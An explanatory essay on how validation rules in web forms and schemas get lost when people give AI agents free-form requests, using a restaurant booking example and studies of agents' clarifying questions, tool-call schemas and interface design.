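# Input checks lost in natural language requests, and how AI agents can restore them

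## Forms, schemas and requests in plain language

Input checks are tests that software runs on a request before acting on it. Most people know them from web forms. A train ticket page rejects an order with no destination, and a hotel page rejects a departure date before the arrival date. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a person by operating other software, let people skip the form and write what they want in a sentence. This is usually quicker, but nothing checks the sentence for gaps before it reaches the agent.

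### Booking a table

A restaurant's online booking form might have four required boxes. The party size must be a whole number from 1 to 12. The customer picks the date from a calendar and the time from a list of slots still free on that date. The last box is for a phone number. If she leaves the phone number blank or enters 15 for the party size, the page marks the box and the booking does not go through. According to web.dev, Google's guide for web developers, the browser runs such checks when a person tries to submit a form and can block submission until the entries pass.

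Now suppose she writes to an agent instead: "Book a table for seven on Friday." This is a free-form request, one made in ordinary language with no boxes or fixed options. It is ambiguous because "seven" could be the party size or the hour, and the two readings call for different bookings. It is also incomplete because the restaurant needs both values and the request gives only one. (The phone number is missing too, though the agent may well have it on file.) The form leaves much less room for these problems, since a 7 in the party-size box means seven people and an empty time box stops the booking.

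People do run into this ambiguity. *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018) announced a Google system that phoned restaurants and hair salons to make appointments, and it gives almost the same example: during a booking, "Ok for 4" can mean the time or the number of people. In a phone call, the answer may lie several sentences back, but a single typed line has no earlier context.

The trade-off between ease and precision is much older than agents. Since the 1970s, researchers have built systems that let people question a database in English, because a formal query language such as SQL requires users to know exactly how the database is laid out. Affolter, Stockinger and Bernstein (2019), in *A Comparative Survey of Recent Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, reviewed 24 of these systems and addressed the long-standing objection that English is too ambiguous for the job. In "all cinemas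 in cities with parking lots", the parking lots may belong to the cinemas or to the cities. "All cinemas in cities with love seats" has the same grammatical ambiguity, but a system can resolve it from the data because only cinemas have love seats. They recommended that a system look for multiple readings, discard those that don't fit the data, and let the user choose among the rest. Much of the current work on agents follows a version of this approach, but agents can also act on a request, so a wrong guess can now cancel a flight instead of just returning the wrong list of cinemas.

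### What a form is made of

A few terms cover nearly everything a form checks.

| Term | Meaning | In the booking form |
|---|---|---|
| Field | A named place for one value | Party size |
| Type | The kind of value a field takes, such as text or a whole number | Party size is a whole number |
| Required field | A field that the person may not leave empty | Phone number |
| List of allowed values | A fixed set of options to pick from | The free time slots |
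| Range | A lowest and a highest value | Party size from 1 to 12 |
| Rule linking two fields | A test of one entry that depends on another | The time must be free on the chosen date |

A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields a request must have and the values each may take. JSON Schema is a common notation for writing schemas, and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, is drafting a specification for it. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026) defines a schema as a list of rules that sort inputs into those that belong to a set and those that do not. A program called a validator applies the rules. An input that passes is valid, but it may still not be what the person wanted.

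Most of the table translates directly into this notation. It has one keyword each for the type, the required fields and the list of allowed values, and a pair for the lowest and highest number. Another keyword links fields. In the draft's example, a meeting invitation may omit both its start and end times, but it may not give an end time without a start time. In a different example, a shop sells a product only in six-packs, so the quantity must be a multiple of six, and an order that gives no quantity counts as one pack. Two short lines of the schema record the shop's decisions about how to sell the product and what to do when a customer gives no number. Such decisions form an implicit specification, which is a statement of what a task needs, contained in its fields and validation rules, though nobody wrote it as a specification.

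As Dusseault and colleagues describe the notation, a validation rule may consult only the schema and the input itself. The restaurant's schema can therefore require a time in the right format, but finding out whether 19:30 on Friday is still free takes a separate check of the reservation database. Web forms divide the work in a similar way, so what the customer sees as one form often involves several layers of checking. MDN's *Using HTML form validation and the Constraint Validation API*, part of a reference site for web developers, separates the basic constraints that an author can set as attributes of a field from the more complex ones that need code.

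### Language models, agents and tool calls

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that responds to text with more text. An agent is an AI system that is built on such a model and also takes actions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model, which interprets the available information and proposes actions, and the harness, the surrounding software that assembles what the model reads and manages its use of tools. The distinction matters because the same model asks more questions under one harness than under another.

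A tool is software that the agent can operate. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts tools into those that only look things up, those that test whether a condition holds, and those that change something. For the restaurant, these would be reading the list of free slots, testing whether a party fits at a table, and making the booking. To use a tool, the agent issues a tool call, a structured instruction with named values. *WebMCP and AI agents*, from Chrome for Developers, gives the example of a call to a tool named "bookSlot" with a date, a time, a name and an email address. Given "Book a table for seven on Friday", the agent has to fill in a set of fields from a request that supplies fewer values than there are fields.

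Schemas still exist, but they now sit between the agent and the booking system, where the person does not see them. Sometimes the schema comes from the old form. *Declarative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) documents an experimental feature of Google's Chrome browser that turns an ordinary form into a tool for agents when the website's author adds a name and a description to it. Required fields stay required, and a drop-down menu becomes a list of allowed values. When an agent calls the tool, the browser fills in the form in plain view. The website's author chooses whether the person must then click "Submit" or the form submits itself.

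Google has built a demonstration of this for an invented restaurant, Le Petit Bistro, which Chrome for Developers (2026) list among their demos. The schema shown in webmcp.cool's *french-bistro* requires a name, a phone number, a date, a time and a number of guests from one to six. If an agent reads "seven" in the ambiguous request as the party size, it has to put 7 in the guests field, which the list of allowed values rules out. If it reads "seven" as the hour, it has no party size, so it may fill in 2, the most common number for a dinner. That call is valid, so if the customer meant seven o'clock for five people, the restaurant lays a table for two and no check fails. The schema forces the agent to fill in every required field, but it doesn't check whether the customer gave the value or the agent made it up.

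### The argument

The case for concern about lost checks comes down to four premises and a recommendation.

1. Validation rules state what a task needs.
2. They expose faults in a request before the system acts on it.
3. A free-form request reaches the agent without passing them.
4. Agents do not reliably supply the missing checks unless someone prompts them to.

Therefore designers should build agents to recover the function of those checks.

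The booking form is decent evidence for the first two points. A new employee who had never taken a reservation could read the four fields and know what to ask a caller. The form also catches a missing time while the customer is still at the screen and can fix it in a few seconds. Without the form, she may not find out until she arrives on Friday evening.

Premise 3 is close to true by definition, but its importance depends on how often a request and its context leave unclear what the person wants. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its words and the available context do not single out the intended actions, and says that an agent that picks one reading anyway is making an assumption about the person. The same words can therefore be clear in one setting and underspecified in another. If the customer had written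 a minute earlier that Ana was coming too and they were now seven, "a table for seven" would have one likely reading, and only the hour would be missing.

Experiments have tested whether agents catch such faults unprompted, and the results are changing quickly. Liu and colleagues gave 17 models pairs of tasks that were identical except for one change, which either removed a value the task needed or made the requested action ambiguous. A model got credit for a pair only if it carried out the sound version and also refused or asked about the faulty one, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Depending on the model, scores ran from 34% to 69% when a value was missing and from 19% to 53% when the action was ambiguous. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model attempted each task once, so small differences between models mean little, but these limits are less likely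 to explain why every model failed many of the pairs.

Huang and colleagues removed part of the instructions for 48 computer tasks, or made it vague, and counted how often agents asked the user a question. The agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs under three of the four harnesses, and in 26.6% under the fourth. Agents can sometimes find a missing fact without asking, but success still fell from 76.5% with full instructions to about 20% on average without them. This drop somewhat overstates the harm, because the failures include runs that stopped to ask and never got a reply, and some that broke rules nobody had told the agent about.

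*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that the weakness may be temporary. In one of its tasks, an agent has to cancel a flight booked under the name Sophia Silva, and its search shows one booking but reports two matches. Across 16 such tasks, 23 of 36 earlier agents went ahead in more than half of their runs, while the newest Claude and GPT models always opened the second record and never acted. But the newest models were no better placed than the rest when the search returned one reservation and gave no hint of another, and they acted in at least 93% of those runs. It would be odd to blame them, since nothing they saw pointed to a second Sophia Silva. The remedy therefore requires a well-designed search as well as a capable model.

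Prompting also makes a large difference. When Zhao and colleagues added one line to the agents' standing instructions, limiting them to what the user's words authorize, the earlier agents' rate of acting on the record in view fell from 54% to 9%. The line also made them more hesitant when only one record matched. Agents can often do the checking, but someone has to decide, as a matter of design, when they should, and accept the delays. An agent can do what the checks did without bringing back the form's boxes. It could ask "Seven people, or seven o'clock?" and then get whichever value is still missing.

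There are serious objections, and they strike at different places.

- A form's rules may record what suits the business or its software, and not what the customer's task needs.
- A request can pass every rule and still be wrong, as when a correctly formatted date falls on the wrong Friday.
- Forms also turn away perfectly good requests, so part of what people lose with them is no loss.
- Tool calls still have to satisfy a schema, so the checks may have moved without disappearing.
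- An agent that knows a customer's habits may work out what "seven" means without asking.
- Questions have a cost, and *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studied programming tasks, reports that performance often levels off or declines as an agent asks more of them.
- The newest models already stop in some situations where earlier ones went ahead, so designers may be building a remedy for a fault that is about to vanish.

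## What validation rules specify

Premise 1 is that validation rules specify what a task needs. Even a rule as short as "party size from 1 to 12" specifies a lot, which is easiest to see from the inputs it excludes.

### A schema as a set of requests

Imagine every request that anyone could send to the restaurant's booking page, including one for "blue" people on the 45th of May. Each rule removes some of these requests, and the schema accepts the rest. If R₁ is the set of requests that pass one rule, R₂ the set that pass another, and so on up to Rₙ, the accepted set A is their overlap:

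A = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

Under the JSON Schema (2020) standard, even the rule for an entry's type checks membership, since an entry passes if it belongs to one of the sets the rule names, such as text or integers. The standard counts any number with a zero fractional part as an integer, so an integer field for the number of people accepts 7.0 but not 6.5.

A schema accepts any input that its rules don't exclude. *Validation of Modern JSON Schema* (Attouche, Baazizi and colleagues, 2023), which formally defines the language, gives the example of a schema with two fields, "data" and "children". An input with the fields "daat" and "hcilreden" passes, because fields are optional unless the schema marks them as required, and a validator ignores names that the schema doesn't mention. If a program sent the restaurant "tiem: 19:30", the input would pass in the same way, and the booking would have no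 time. A designer who anticipates this mistake can prevent it by marking the time as required or by forbidding unknown fields.

Suppose the restaurant offers 30 days, ten time slots a day and twelve party sizes, and everything is still free. Leaving the phone number aside, the form accepts 12 × 30 × 10 = 3,600 different bookings, and a completed form specifies exactly one of them. "Book a table for seven on Friday" fits ten bookings if seven is the party size and twelve if it is the hour. One booking, for seven people at seven o'clock, fits both readings, so the request leaves 21 possible bookings.

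### The decisions behind the booking form

Each exclusion reflects a choice that someone at the restaurant made or at least accepted. The form and the choices below are invented, but choices like these are ordinary.

| Rule | What it excludes | Decision it could record |
|---|---|---|
| Party size is a whole number | "A few", 6.5 | The restaurant counts seats, and a small child takes a whole one |
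| At least 1 | 0 | Nobody can hold a table without saying how many will come |
| At most 12 | 13 and above | The largest table seats twelve, and the manager arranges bigger parties by phone |
| Date comes from the calendar | Mondays, last week, next year | The restaurant closes on Mondays and books 30 open days ahead |
| Time comes from the free slots | 19:10, or 19:30 on a full evening | The kitchen takes new tables every half hour and does not overbook |
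| Phone number is required | An empty box | Staff call a party that is late before giving its table away |

The right-hand column is a fair description of how the restaurant takes bookings, but the form contains only the left-hand column, so it records each decision without the reason for it. An employee could apply a rule correctly for years without knowing the reason, but sometimes the reason matters. If party size stops at 12 because of the largest table, a party of 13 might be happy with two tables. If it stops there because the kitchen can't cook for more people at once, two tables won't help.

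When a rule is left out, whoever builds or uses the system has to make the decision. The UT Austin lecture *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity* illustrates this with a rate limiter, a program that stops clients from sending too many requests. Each client has a balance of tokens that refills over time, and each request uses some of them. The written brief listed the inputs and their types. It did not specify whether a request could use zero or a negative number of tokens, or what should happen when a request needed more tokens than the balance could ever hold.

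Six AI coding agents built the limiter from this brief. All six programs accepted a cost of zero, which the lecture's intended rules reject. Five accepted a cost of −1, and in four of those the client's balance rose above its maximum. Given a cost of 10 and a maximum balance of 5, five of the six gave the client a retry time, although the request could never succeed. The agents' agreement was not evidence that they were right, because they had filled the gaps from the same programming conventions. The rule "cost must be greater than zero" would have settled the first two cases.

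### Preconditions and types

Programmers have written down what a piece of software needs from its inputs for more than half a century. In 1969, Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation for it:

P {Q} R

Q is a program, P is the precondition, which holds before Q starts, and R is what will then be true when Q finishes. For the restaurant, Q would be the booking program, and P would require a party of 1 to 12, a free slot and a phone number. R would be that the restaurant has reserved a table for that party in that slot.

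Hoare's example divides one whole number, x, by another, y, through repeated subtraction. The program starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q of 0. As long as y is no larger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Hoare proved that at the end x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y. His proof needs no precondition because it covers only runs that finish. If y is 0, each subtraction leaves r unchanged and the program runs forever. A designer who wants an answer every time has to add the precondition y > 0. On a form, this would be a validation rule that the divisor must be at least 1, which is a real requirement of the task.

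Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, turned preconditions into a method for dividing responsibility between two pieces of software. He uses the example of a courier in Paris. The client must supply a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. In return, the courier delivers it within four hours. The limits on the package are the precondition. The client has to meet them, so the courier doesn't have to handle packages that exceed them. Artima's *Design by Contract* describes the same benefit, that the supplier has fewer cases to handle.

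This suggests a small correction to premise 1. A precondition states what the supplier needs to do its part, but the task as the customer sees it may need more. Meyer also had a "No Hidden Clauses" rule, under which a client who meets the stated conditions owes nothing further. Real forms often break this rule. For example, the restaurant would break it by accepting a valid booking for seven and then turning the party away because two of them are children, if no field on the form covered that condition.

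A schema of this kind also covers only half of a contract. It omits the postcondition, Hoare's R, which states what the supplier will deliver. Meyer treats a missing postcondition as one that is always true, so the supplier promises nothing. The restaurant's validation rules specify what a booking request must contain, but they don't commit the restaurant to keeping the table.

The analogy is weaker when a person fills in the fields. According to the tutorial for Eiffel, a programming language built around contracts, a contract governs two software modules and is not a way to catch a person's typing mistakes. A broken precondition means the calling program has a bug, whereas a customer who enters 15 should get a helpful message. The analogy fits better when an agent fills in the fields, since both sides are then software.

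Types, which classify values by how a program may use them, are the other concept closely related to validation rules. In *On Understanding Types, Data Abstraction, and Polymorphism*, Cardelli and Wegner (1985) treat a type as a set of values drawn from all those a program could compute, subject to some technical conditions. Any set of integers qualifies, so "1 to 12" is a type in their sense. They explain that types are useful because raw memory holds only strings of bits, and the same string could stand for a letter or a number, depending on how a program interprets it. Similarly, it is unclear how to interpret the "seven" in the customer's message until it goes into a field.

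A type checker catches some mistakes before a program runs, just as a booking form catches some before the booking goes through. Milner (1978), in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming*, proved that a program that passes his checker cannot "go wrong". He meant only that the program will never make certain errors, such as adding a number to a true-or-false value. A payroll program that adds tax to wages instead of deducting it can still pass. Milner's checker also rejects some useful programs, and Cardelli and Wegner accept a loss of flexibility as one drawback of checking early.

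### Well formed, feasible, wanted

The payroll program shows why "correct" is too vague a word to use in a request. The word covers three questions, and each needs different information to answer.

- Is the request well formed? The schema and the request are enough to tell.
- Can the system carry it out? This depends on the state of the world, such as which tables are free.
- Is it what the person wanted? Only the person can settle this for certain, although her earlier messages may give strong evidence.

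Sigdel and Baral use nearly the same division for agents in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026). They call the first two parts interface validity and execution validity. A tool call that passes the schema but is unproductive or doesn't suit the task counts as semantic misuse.

Suppose an agent turns "Book a table for seven on Friday" into a booking for seven people at 20:00 and adds the customer's phone number from its records. Every field has an allowed value, so the request is well formed. A large table is free, so the restaurant accepts the booking. But the customer wanted a table for two at seven o'clock. No rule about party size or opening hours could have caught this, because a party of seven at eight is a normal booking.

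Feasibility is hard to specify because it can change between the check and the action. Meyer discusses a program that confirms a queue has room and then adds an item to it. If several programs share the queue, another may fill the last place before the item is added. Similarly, someone else can book a restaurant's last large table on a Friday while an agent is reading the list of free slots. The restaurant's system therefore has to check availability again at the moment of booking.

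Hoare wrote that the most important property of a program is "whether it accomplishes the intentions of ...". His methods could help with this only if someone first described those intentions rigorously. That is reasonable to expect of a team writing a division program, but it's a lot to ask of someone asking an AI agent to order dinner.

### What happens when agents get the rules

An agent that has validation rules should do better if the rules contain useful information about the task, but the benefit could come from the information or from the formal notation. Sigdel and Baral designed an experiment to separate the two. They wrote one master description of each tool, listing its fields, types, required values and limits, and generated both prose and a JSON Schema from it, so that both versions contained the same facts. One group of runs got the prose, another got the schema, and a third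 got the schema and, whenever a call broke a rule, a detailed error message naming the field at fault.

The agent had to diagnose faults in a simulated software system by searching logs, reading configuration files and running tests. It had between 3 and 12 steps to finish each of the eight tasks. Sigdel and Baral excluded 12 runs that timed out, which left 276 to score.

| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema and detailed errors |
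|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that could not run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Valid calls that did not suit the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The schema cut malformed calls by about a third, but unsuitable calls more than tripled. Only a valid call can count as unsuitable, so an agent that makes more valid calls has more chances to make an unsuitable one. The increase therefore doesn't show that schemas make agents choose worse actions. If no call is counted twice, the three kinds of faulty call total 6.86 per run with prose and 6.75 with the schema. Most likely, the agent had little idea how to solve the tasks, and the schema improved the format of its calls without improving its choice of actions.

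The detailed error messages made no measurable difference, although they should help an agent repair a call. However, the experiment used only one model, Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct, which has half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and is tiny by current standards. It solved nothing under any condition, so we can't tell from the results whether a schema helps an agent that can succeed. Sigdel and Baral call the study a pilot and limit their claims accordingly.

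There are good reasons not to extend its results to larger models. *TSCG* (2026) reports that models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, much bigger than this one, get only 0 to 49% of tool calls right when given more than 15 tools described in JSON schemas. Newer models handle a change of format far better than older ones. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) gave 14 models the same schemas as JSON calls and as typed Python code. Eleven did at least as well with the Python, including all five Anthropic models and the three newest GPT generations, while three older GPT models did worse.

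*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a stronger study of almost the same question. It tested twelve models from eight families on ordinary search tasks, running their calls against live commercial services. One service searches for people by department. Its description gave only one example, "executive", of the eighteen terms that the researchers found it would accept. Every model that made a call got the term wrong, in all 88 attempts. Some asked for "information security" staff, then tried "security", "cybersecurity" or "infosec". The accepted term was "it", and the service returned zero results for these other terms without reporting an error. When the researchers added the full list of terms to the schema, the failures fell to 0 out of 89.

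In that case the schema gave the models facts they hadn't had before. Two other fields on the same service are closer to Sigdel and Baral's comparison, because their descriptions already listed the accepted values in prose. On those fields the models failed in 9 of 178 attempts, and adding the list to the schema reduced this to 1 of 176. So most of the benefit came from writing the values down, whether in prose or in the schema. That supports premise 1, since the use of "it" for information security is a fact about the task that even a very intelligent model couldn't reliably guess.

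Formal notation matters more for catching an error than for preventing one. Li and colleagues also sent deliberately altered values to services from 27 vendors. The services correctly understood some of these values. Of the rest, all 111 that broke a machine-readable rule produced an error, but 44 of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in the documentation produced a wrong or empty result with no warning.

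In their most interesting case, a car-listing service's documentation described a vehicle's condition as "used or new" but omitted the code the service accepted for certified pre-owned cars. When the task was to find certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" in all 23 attempts. They got 21 plausible listings, all from a valid and feasible request for the wrong thing. This stopped when the schema listed every accepted value. So a better schema can sometimes prevent an unsuitable call, contrary to what Sigdel and Baral's averages might suggest. It helps when the model has been told what the person wants but not how to express it in a call.

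The 88 failures all involve one field on one service, so the evidence is narrow despite the number of models tested, and the model tests covered only three vendors. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with Monid, the company whose gateway they used to reach the services. Still, the pattern held across very different models and has a simple explanation.

Li and colleagues' survey of public documentation gives less support to premise 1. Of the 721,320 fields they examined in 2,501 published descriptions of online services, only 15.2% had a list of allowed values, a required format or pattern, or a numerical limit. The count excludes basic types and required fields, and many fields, such as a person's name, need no such rule. But 40.1% of the documents included at least one restriction in prose that was missing from the schema. Many real schemas record much less of what their designers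 knew than the restaurant's form does.

### Permitted and wanted

One could accept all of this and still object that a list of allowed values isn't a specification, because it defines what the customer may enter, while a specification should define what someone wants. For example, the rule "from 1 to 12" on a restaurant's booking form doesn't request a table for anyone.

The objection draws on a real distinction between stating a fact and stating a wish. *Optative vs. indicative moods*, a set of University of Washington course notes, takes this distinction from the software theorist Michael Jackson and warns that specifications often blur it. Its example is a rule that everyone on an escalator is wearing shoes. Written as a formula, the rule looks like a fact about escalators, but it is a wish, and someone barefoot can still step on. "Party size is from 1 to 12" is a wish in the same sense.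 Parties of 15 exist, but the restaurant would prefer that they phone.

A rule about requests in general still expresses a wish, and specifications usually take this form. Hoare noted that statements of what a program should do usually give general properties and relationships of its variables, rather than a particular value for each. An order for bolts between 9.9 and 10.1 millimetres wide is a specification even though countless bolts would satisfy it, because the buyer would be content with any of them.

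The bolt example also shows where the objection is right. The restaurant will accept any party from 1 to 12, so the range fully specifies what the restaurant needs. But the customer wants a table for two, and a table for nine would be useless to her. The form gets her specification one value at a time, because she can't continue until she has filled in the boxes.

Premise 1 is therefore true if "what a task needs" means the information the service requires and the limits on what it will do.

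## How forms help people state a request and catch mistakes early

The restaurant's booking form shows a customer what she has to decide and rejects faulty entries. A form can do one without the other. A paper form, for example, has boxes to fill in but accepts whatever she writes in them.

An empty box in a form prevents many faults by reminding people to supply the value. Premise 2 leaves this out because it covers only rejection, where validation rules expose faults in a request before the system acts on it. An agent that waits for a finished request can't prevent faults by reminding people as they write.

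### Recognition and recall

Psychologists distinguish recognition, which is knowing something when you see it, from recall, which is retrieving it from memory unaided. *Recognition is Easy; Recall is Hard*, a chapter of the textbook *Designing with the Mind in Mind*, explains that a new perception reactivates the memory in recognition, whereas other brain activity must do so in recall. Designers often give this difference as the reason people find menus easier than typed commands.

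With the booking form, the customer mostly has to recognize the option she wants. She reads the free times and picks 19:30. If she writes to an agent instead, she has to remember that the restaurant needs a time and guess which times it offers. This is easy for a dinner, since most adults know how restaurants work. It is much harder for someone insuring a boat for the first time, who may not know that the insurer needs to know where the boat is kept in winter.

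Older work on interfaces described a gulf of execution, the difficulty of working out how to make a system do what you want, and a gulf of evaluation, the difficulty of working out what it did. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models narrow the gulf of execution, since people can say what they want, but open a gulf of envisioning, the distance between a person's initial intention and a prompt that would get a good result. This new gulf has three parts: not knowing what the task should be, not knowing how to instruct the model, and not knowing what to expect from the output.

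Subramonyam and colleagues use the prompt "Write a toast for Taylor" as their main example. A better prompt would mention that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring, that the toast should last about five minutes, and that it should include a joke and something about golf. Someone writing the toast herself would face each of these decisions while writing. If she delegates it, she may not notice them, and then she has no clear standard for judging the draft. Subramonyam and colleagues compare this to explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one, where people leave out steps that doing the task would have reminded them of.

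They suggest a form-like remedy, a "prompt prompter" that detects which elements a request lacks, such as the intended audience, and asks for them. They also suggest templates that change as the person's intentions develop.

This theory is built from cognitive science and a review of existing tools, so it doesn't show how often the gulf leads to bad results. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the gulf a core challenge, but its evidence that people struggle to write detailed prompts dates from 2023, and instructing a model has probably become easier since then. Better models help less with decisions the person hasn't made yet, because there is no settled intention to infer.

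### Dijkstra's objection to programming in English

The best-known attack on giving computers instructions in ordinary language is Dijkstra's *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1978). Dijkstra explained that early programmers wrote machine code, which had almost no redundancy, so a slip could easily produce a different instruction that the machine would also carry out. Later programming languages had stricter rules, and many silly mistakes broke one of them. The programmer then got an error message instead of a wrong answer, though Dijkstra noted that some people found the error messages more annoying.

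He also challenged the idea that a machine that understood English would make life easier for its users. That idea assumes that the amount of work is fixed and that the machine could take on more of it. But communicating across an interface is also work, and changing the interface can add work on both sides. In the restaurant example, the agent has to interpret "seven" and the customer has to answer its question or check its guess, which neither had to do with the form.

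His evidence came from mathematics, which he thought had stagnated whenever people did it in words. Symbols later let schoolchildren do what had once taken genius. For example, "a number whose square is six more than the number itself" takes a moment to understand, but anyone who has learned some algebra can start solving x² = x + 6 immediately.

Dijkstra expected natural language programming to fail. He suspected that machines programmed this way would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use". He also guessed that if computing had started with only ordinary language, people might have needed a few thousand years to develop a sufficiently well-defined formal system from it.

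Language models have made the prediction of failure out of date. *FASTRIC* (2025) recounts that an earlier system, Attempto Controlled English, accepted only a subset of English that a machine could parse and never scaled. Models trained to follow instructions removed that restriction. They were indeed difficult to make, but people with no training now use them to write working programs. Nobody can directly refute the guess about a few thousand years, because it concerns an imaginary history, but it looks much less plausible now that models turn English into formal code in minutes.

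His point about error messages still holds. "A table for seven" could mean seven people or seven o'clock, but it breaks no rule of English, so nothing in the language marks it as a mistake. A capable model may detect the ambiguity, but a form with a required time field catches a missing time every time. Fluency can even make matters worse. An old system had to reject a sentence it could not parse, whereas a language model can turn either reading into a valid booking.

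Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, try to define precisely when formal notation is worth the trouble. They measure information in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. The restaurant's form accepts 3,600 possible bookings. If all are equally likely, specifying one takes log₂ 3,600, or about 11.8 bits. A customer who wants a table for two at 19:30 on any of the 30 available days would accept 30 of those bookings, so her request needs to supply only log₂(3,600 / 30), or about 6.9 bits. They call this smaller quantity the task's specificity, σ.

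A formal description specifies everything, whether or not the person cares about it. Its length is therefore the full information H plus any redundancy R in the notation. A description in ordinary language needs at least σ bits plus a translation gap Δ, which is the cost of describing one narrow subject in a language suited to every subject. Ordinary language can be shorter only if:

σ < H + R − Δ

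Suppose R is 1 bit and Δ is 4 bits (both figures are invented). The threshold is then 11.8 + 1 − 4 = 8.8 bits. The customer who would take any day is below it, so a sentence may suit her better. A customer who wants one particular booking is above it, so she can't do better than the form.

These differences are trivial for a dinner reservation, since anyone can type a complete booking in one line, but they matter more for something like a picture. Wagner and colleagues calculate that picking out one 250-by-250-pixel image from all possible images would take at least 300,000 characters, about the length of a novel. They concede that most of those images look like static and that people want only a small fraction of them. They also accept that learning a formal notation takes effort, which makes ordinary language worthwhile for more tasks than the formula alone suggests.

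Length is a poor measure of what went wrong with "seven", because "seven people at eight" is only three more words. The more useful point is that even a better model needs the missing information. If the customer's choice of time isn't in her message or in anything else the agent knows, the agent has to ask or guess.

### Making maps with controls and with prompts

Dijkstra argued, without an experiment, that a more natural interface could make more work for people. Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* They asked 18 people, two-thirds of them professional data journalists, to create programs that display interactive maps. Half were experienced JavaScript programmers and half were near-novices, though many of these were expert mapmakers.

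Each participant used three tools, in an order that varied between people. One was cartokit, a mapping program with menus, buttons and sliders that writes the code as the person works. Another was cartokit with an added prompt box. The third was GitHub Copilot, a general coding assistant that participants could use only through prompts. Both prompting tools used GPT-5. With each tool, participants had 30 minutes to reproduce a map from *The Washington Post* and then 10 minutes to make a map of their own. They rated their workload from 0 to 20 on a standard NASA questionnaire.

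| | Controls | Controls and prompts | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the map | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Median time | 5 min 17 s | 7 min 11 s | Over 30 min |
| Workload, reproducing a map | 4.33 | 4.86 | 10.02 |
| Workload, making their own | 4.88 | 4.95 | 10.51 |

Adding prompts to the controls made no clear difference to time or workload. Ziegler and colleagues compared each person's time using the controls alone with their time using both. The median participant took 4 minutes 23 seconds longer with both, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about 2 minutes faster to 7.6 minutes slower.

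Only 181 of the 2,946 edits participants made with the combined tool, or about 6%, came from prompts. Participants wrote 55 prompts in all, and one prompt could make several edits. Most people worked down the panel of controls from the type of map to details such as colour. Ziegler and colleagues explain this as recognition replacing recall, because participants could look for the control that would make an edit instead of working out how to describe it. One participant never asked the model for more complex spatial analysis because there were no controls for it.

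Prompts were most useful for repetitive work. Some participants styled one layer of a map by hand and then asked the model to apply the same style to another. Others set a series of colour thresholds with one sentence. A prompt also helped a participant who couldn't find a data column in a menu because the program's current settings allowed only numerical data. The participant asked how to show each plant's power source, and the model fixed the problem in three edits.

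Experience with the controls also seems to have carried over to writing prompts. Ten participants who used either version of cartokit before Copilot organized their Copilot prompts around cartokit's controls, naming a type of map, a data column and a way of grouping the values. Three of the four near-novices who finished with Copilot had used cartokit beforehand, but that is about what we would expect by chance, since two-thirds of all participants used cartokit first.

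In the combined tool, the model's edits had to satisfy a schema, which required, for example, that a colour be a valid six-character code. Neither version of cartokit could produce a broken program, while more than half the participants at some point got code from Copilot that displayed nothing. Near-novices often got stuck when this happened because they couldn't tell the model what was wrong. But the schema did not catch every error. One participant asked for a map coloured by the Democrats' lead, and the model used the total number of votes instead. The map looked plausible, and the participant missed the mistake.

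The comparison with Copilot exaggerates the advantage of controls. Cartokit is built for making maps like these, whereas Copilot is a general assistant that can write almost any program. All 18 participants had used mapping or graphics software with similar controls, but only 11 had programmed with a language model before. Nobody used cartokit with prompts alone, which would have shown how much of the gap came from the controls rather than the specialized tool.

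The 6% figure is better evidence because people chose between clicking and prompting within one program. However, ten participants gave up on prompts after the model failed or timed out, and some of them might have kept using prompts if the model had been faster and more reliable.

Newer agents have closed much of the gap with controls. In July 2026, Ziegler and colleagues gave the three map tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 4.8 model. It completed two without help and the third after two corrective prompts from the lead researcher. Each task took between 6 minutes 36 seconds and 20 minutes 36 seconds. The researchers expect that in a new study with such an agent, completion rates and times would be closer to those with controls.

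So Copilot's 50% is weak evidence of what agents can do now. But Claude Code started with a written task description and a picture of the finished map. Someone with only a rough idea of the map she wants would still have to work out what to ask for, and the controls help with that.

### Stopping a request until someone fixes it

A required field can stop a request from going further until the person fills it in. Designers call this a forcing function. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, a set of teaching materials, defines it as something that stops a behaviour from continuing until the person has corrected the problem. It gives the example of Audi cars, which were reported in the 1980s to lurch when drivers shifted out of "park". Drivers now have to press the brake before they can shift.

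Donald Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* lists three kinds of forcing function: interlocks, lock-ins and lock-outs. An interlock makes people do things in the right order, a lock-in stops them from ending something too soon, and a lock-out keeps them away from something dangerous. A required field is an interlock, since the customer has to give a time before she can submit the booking.

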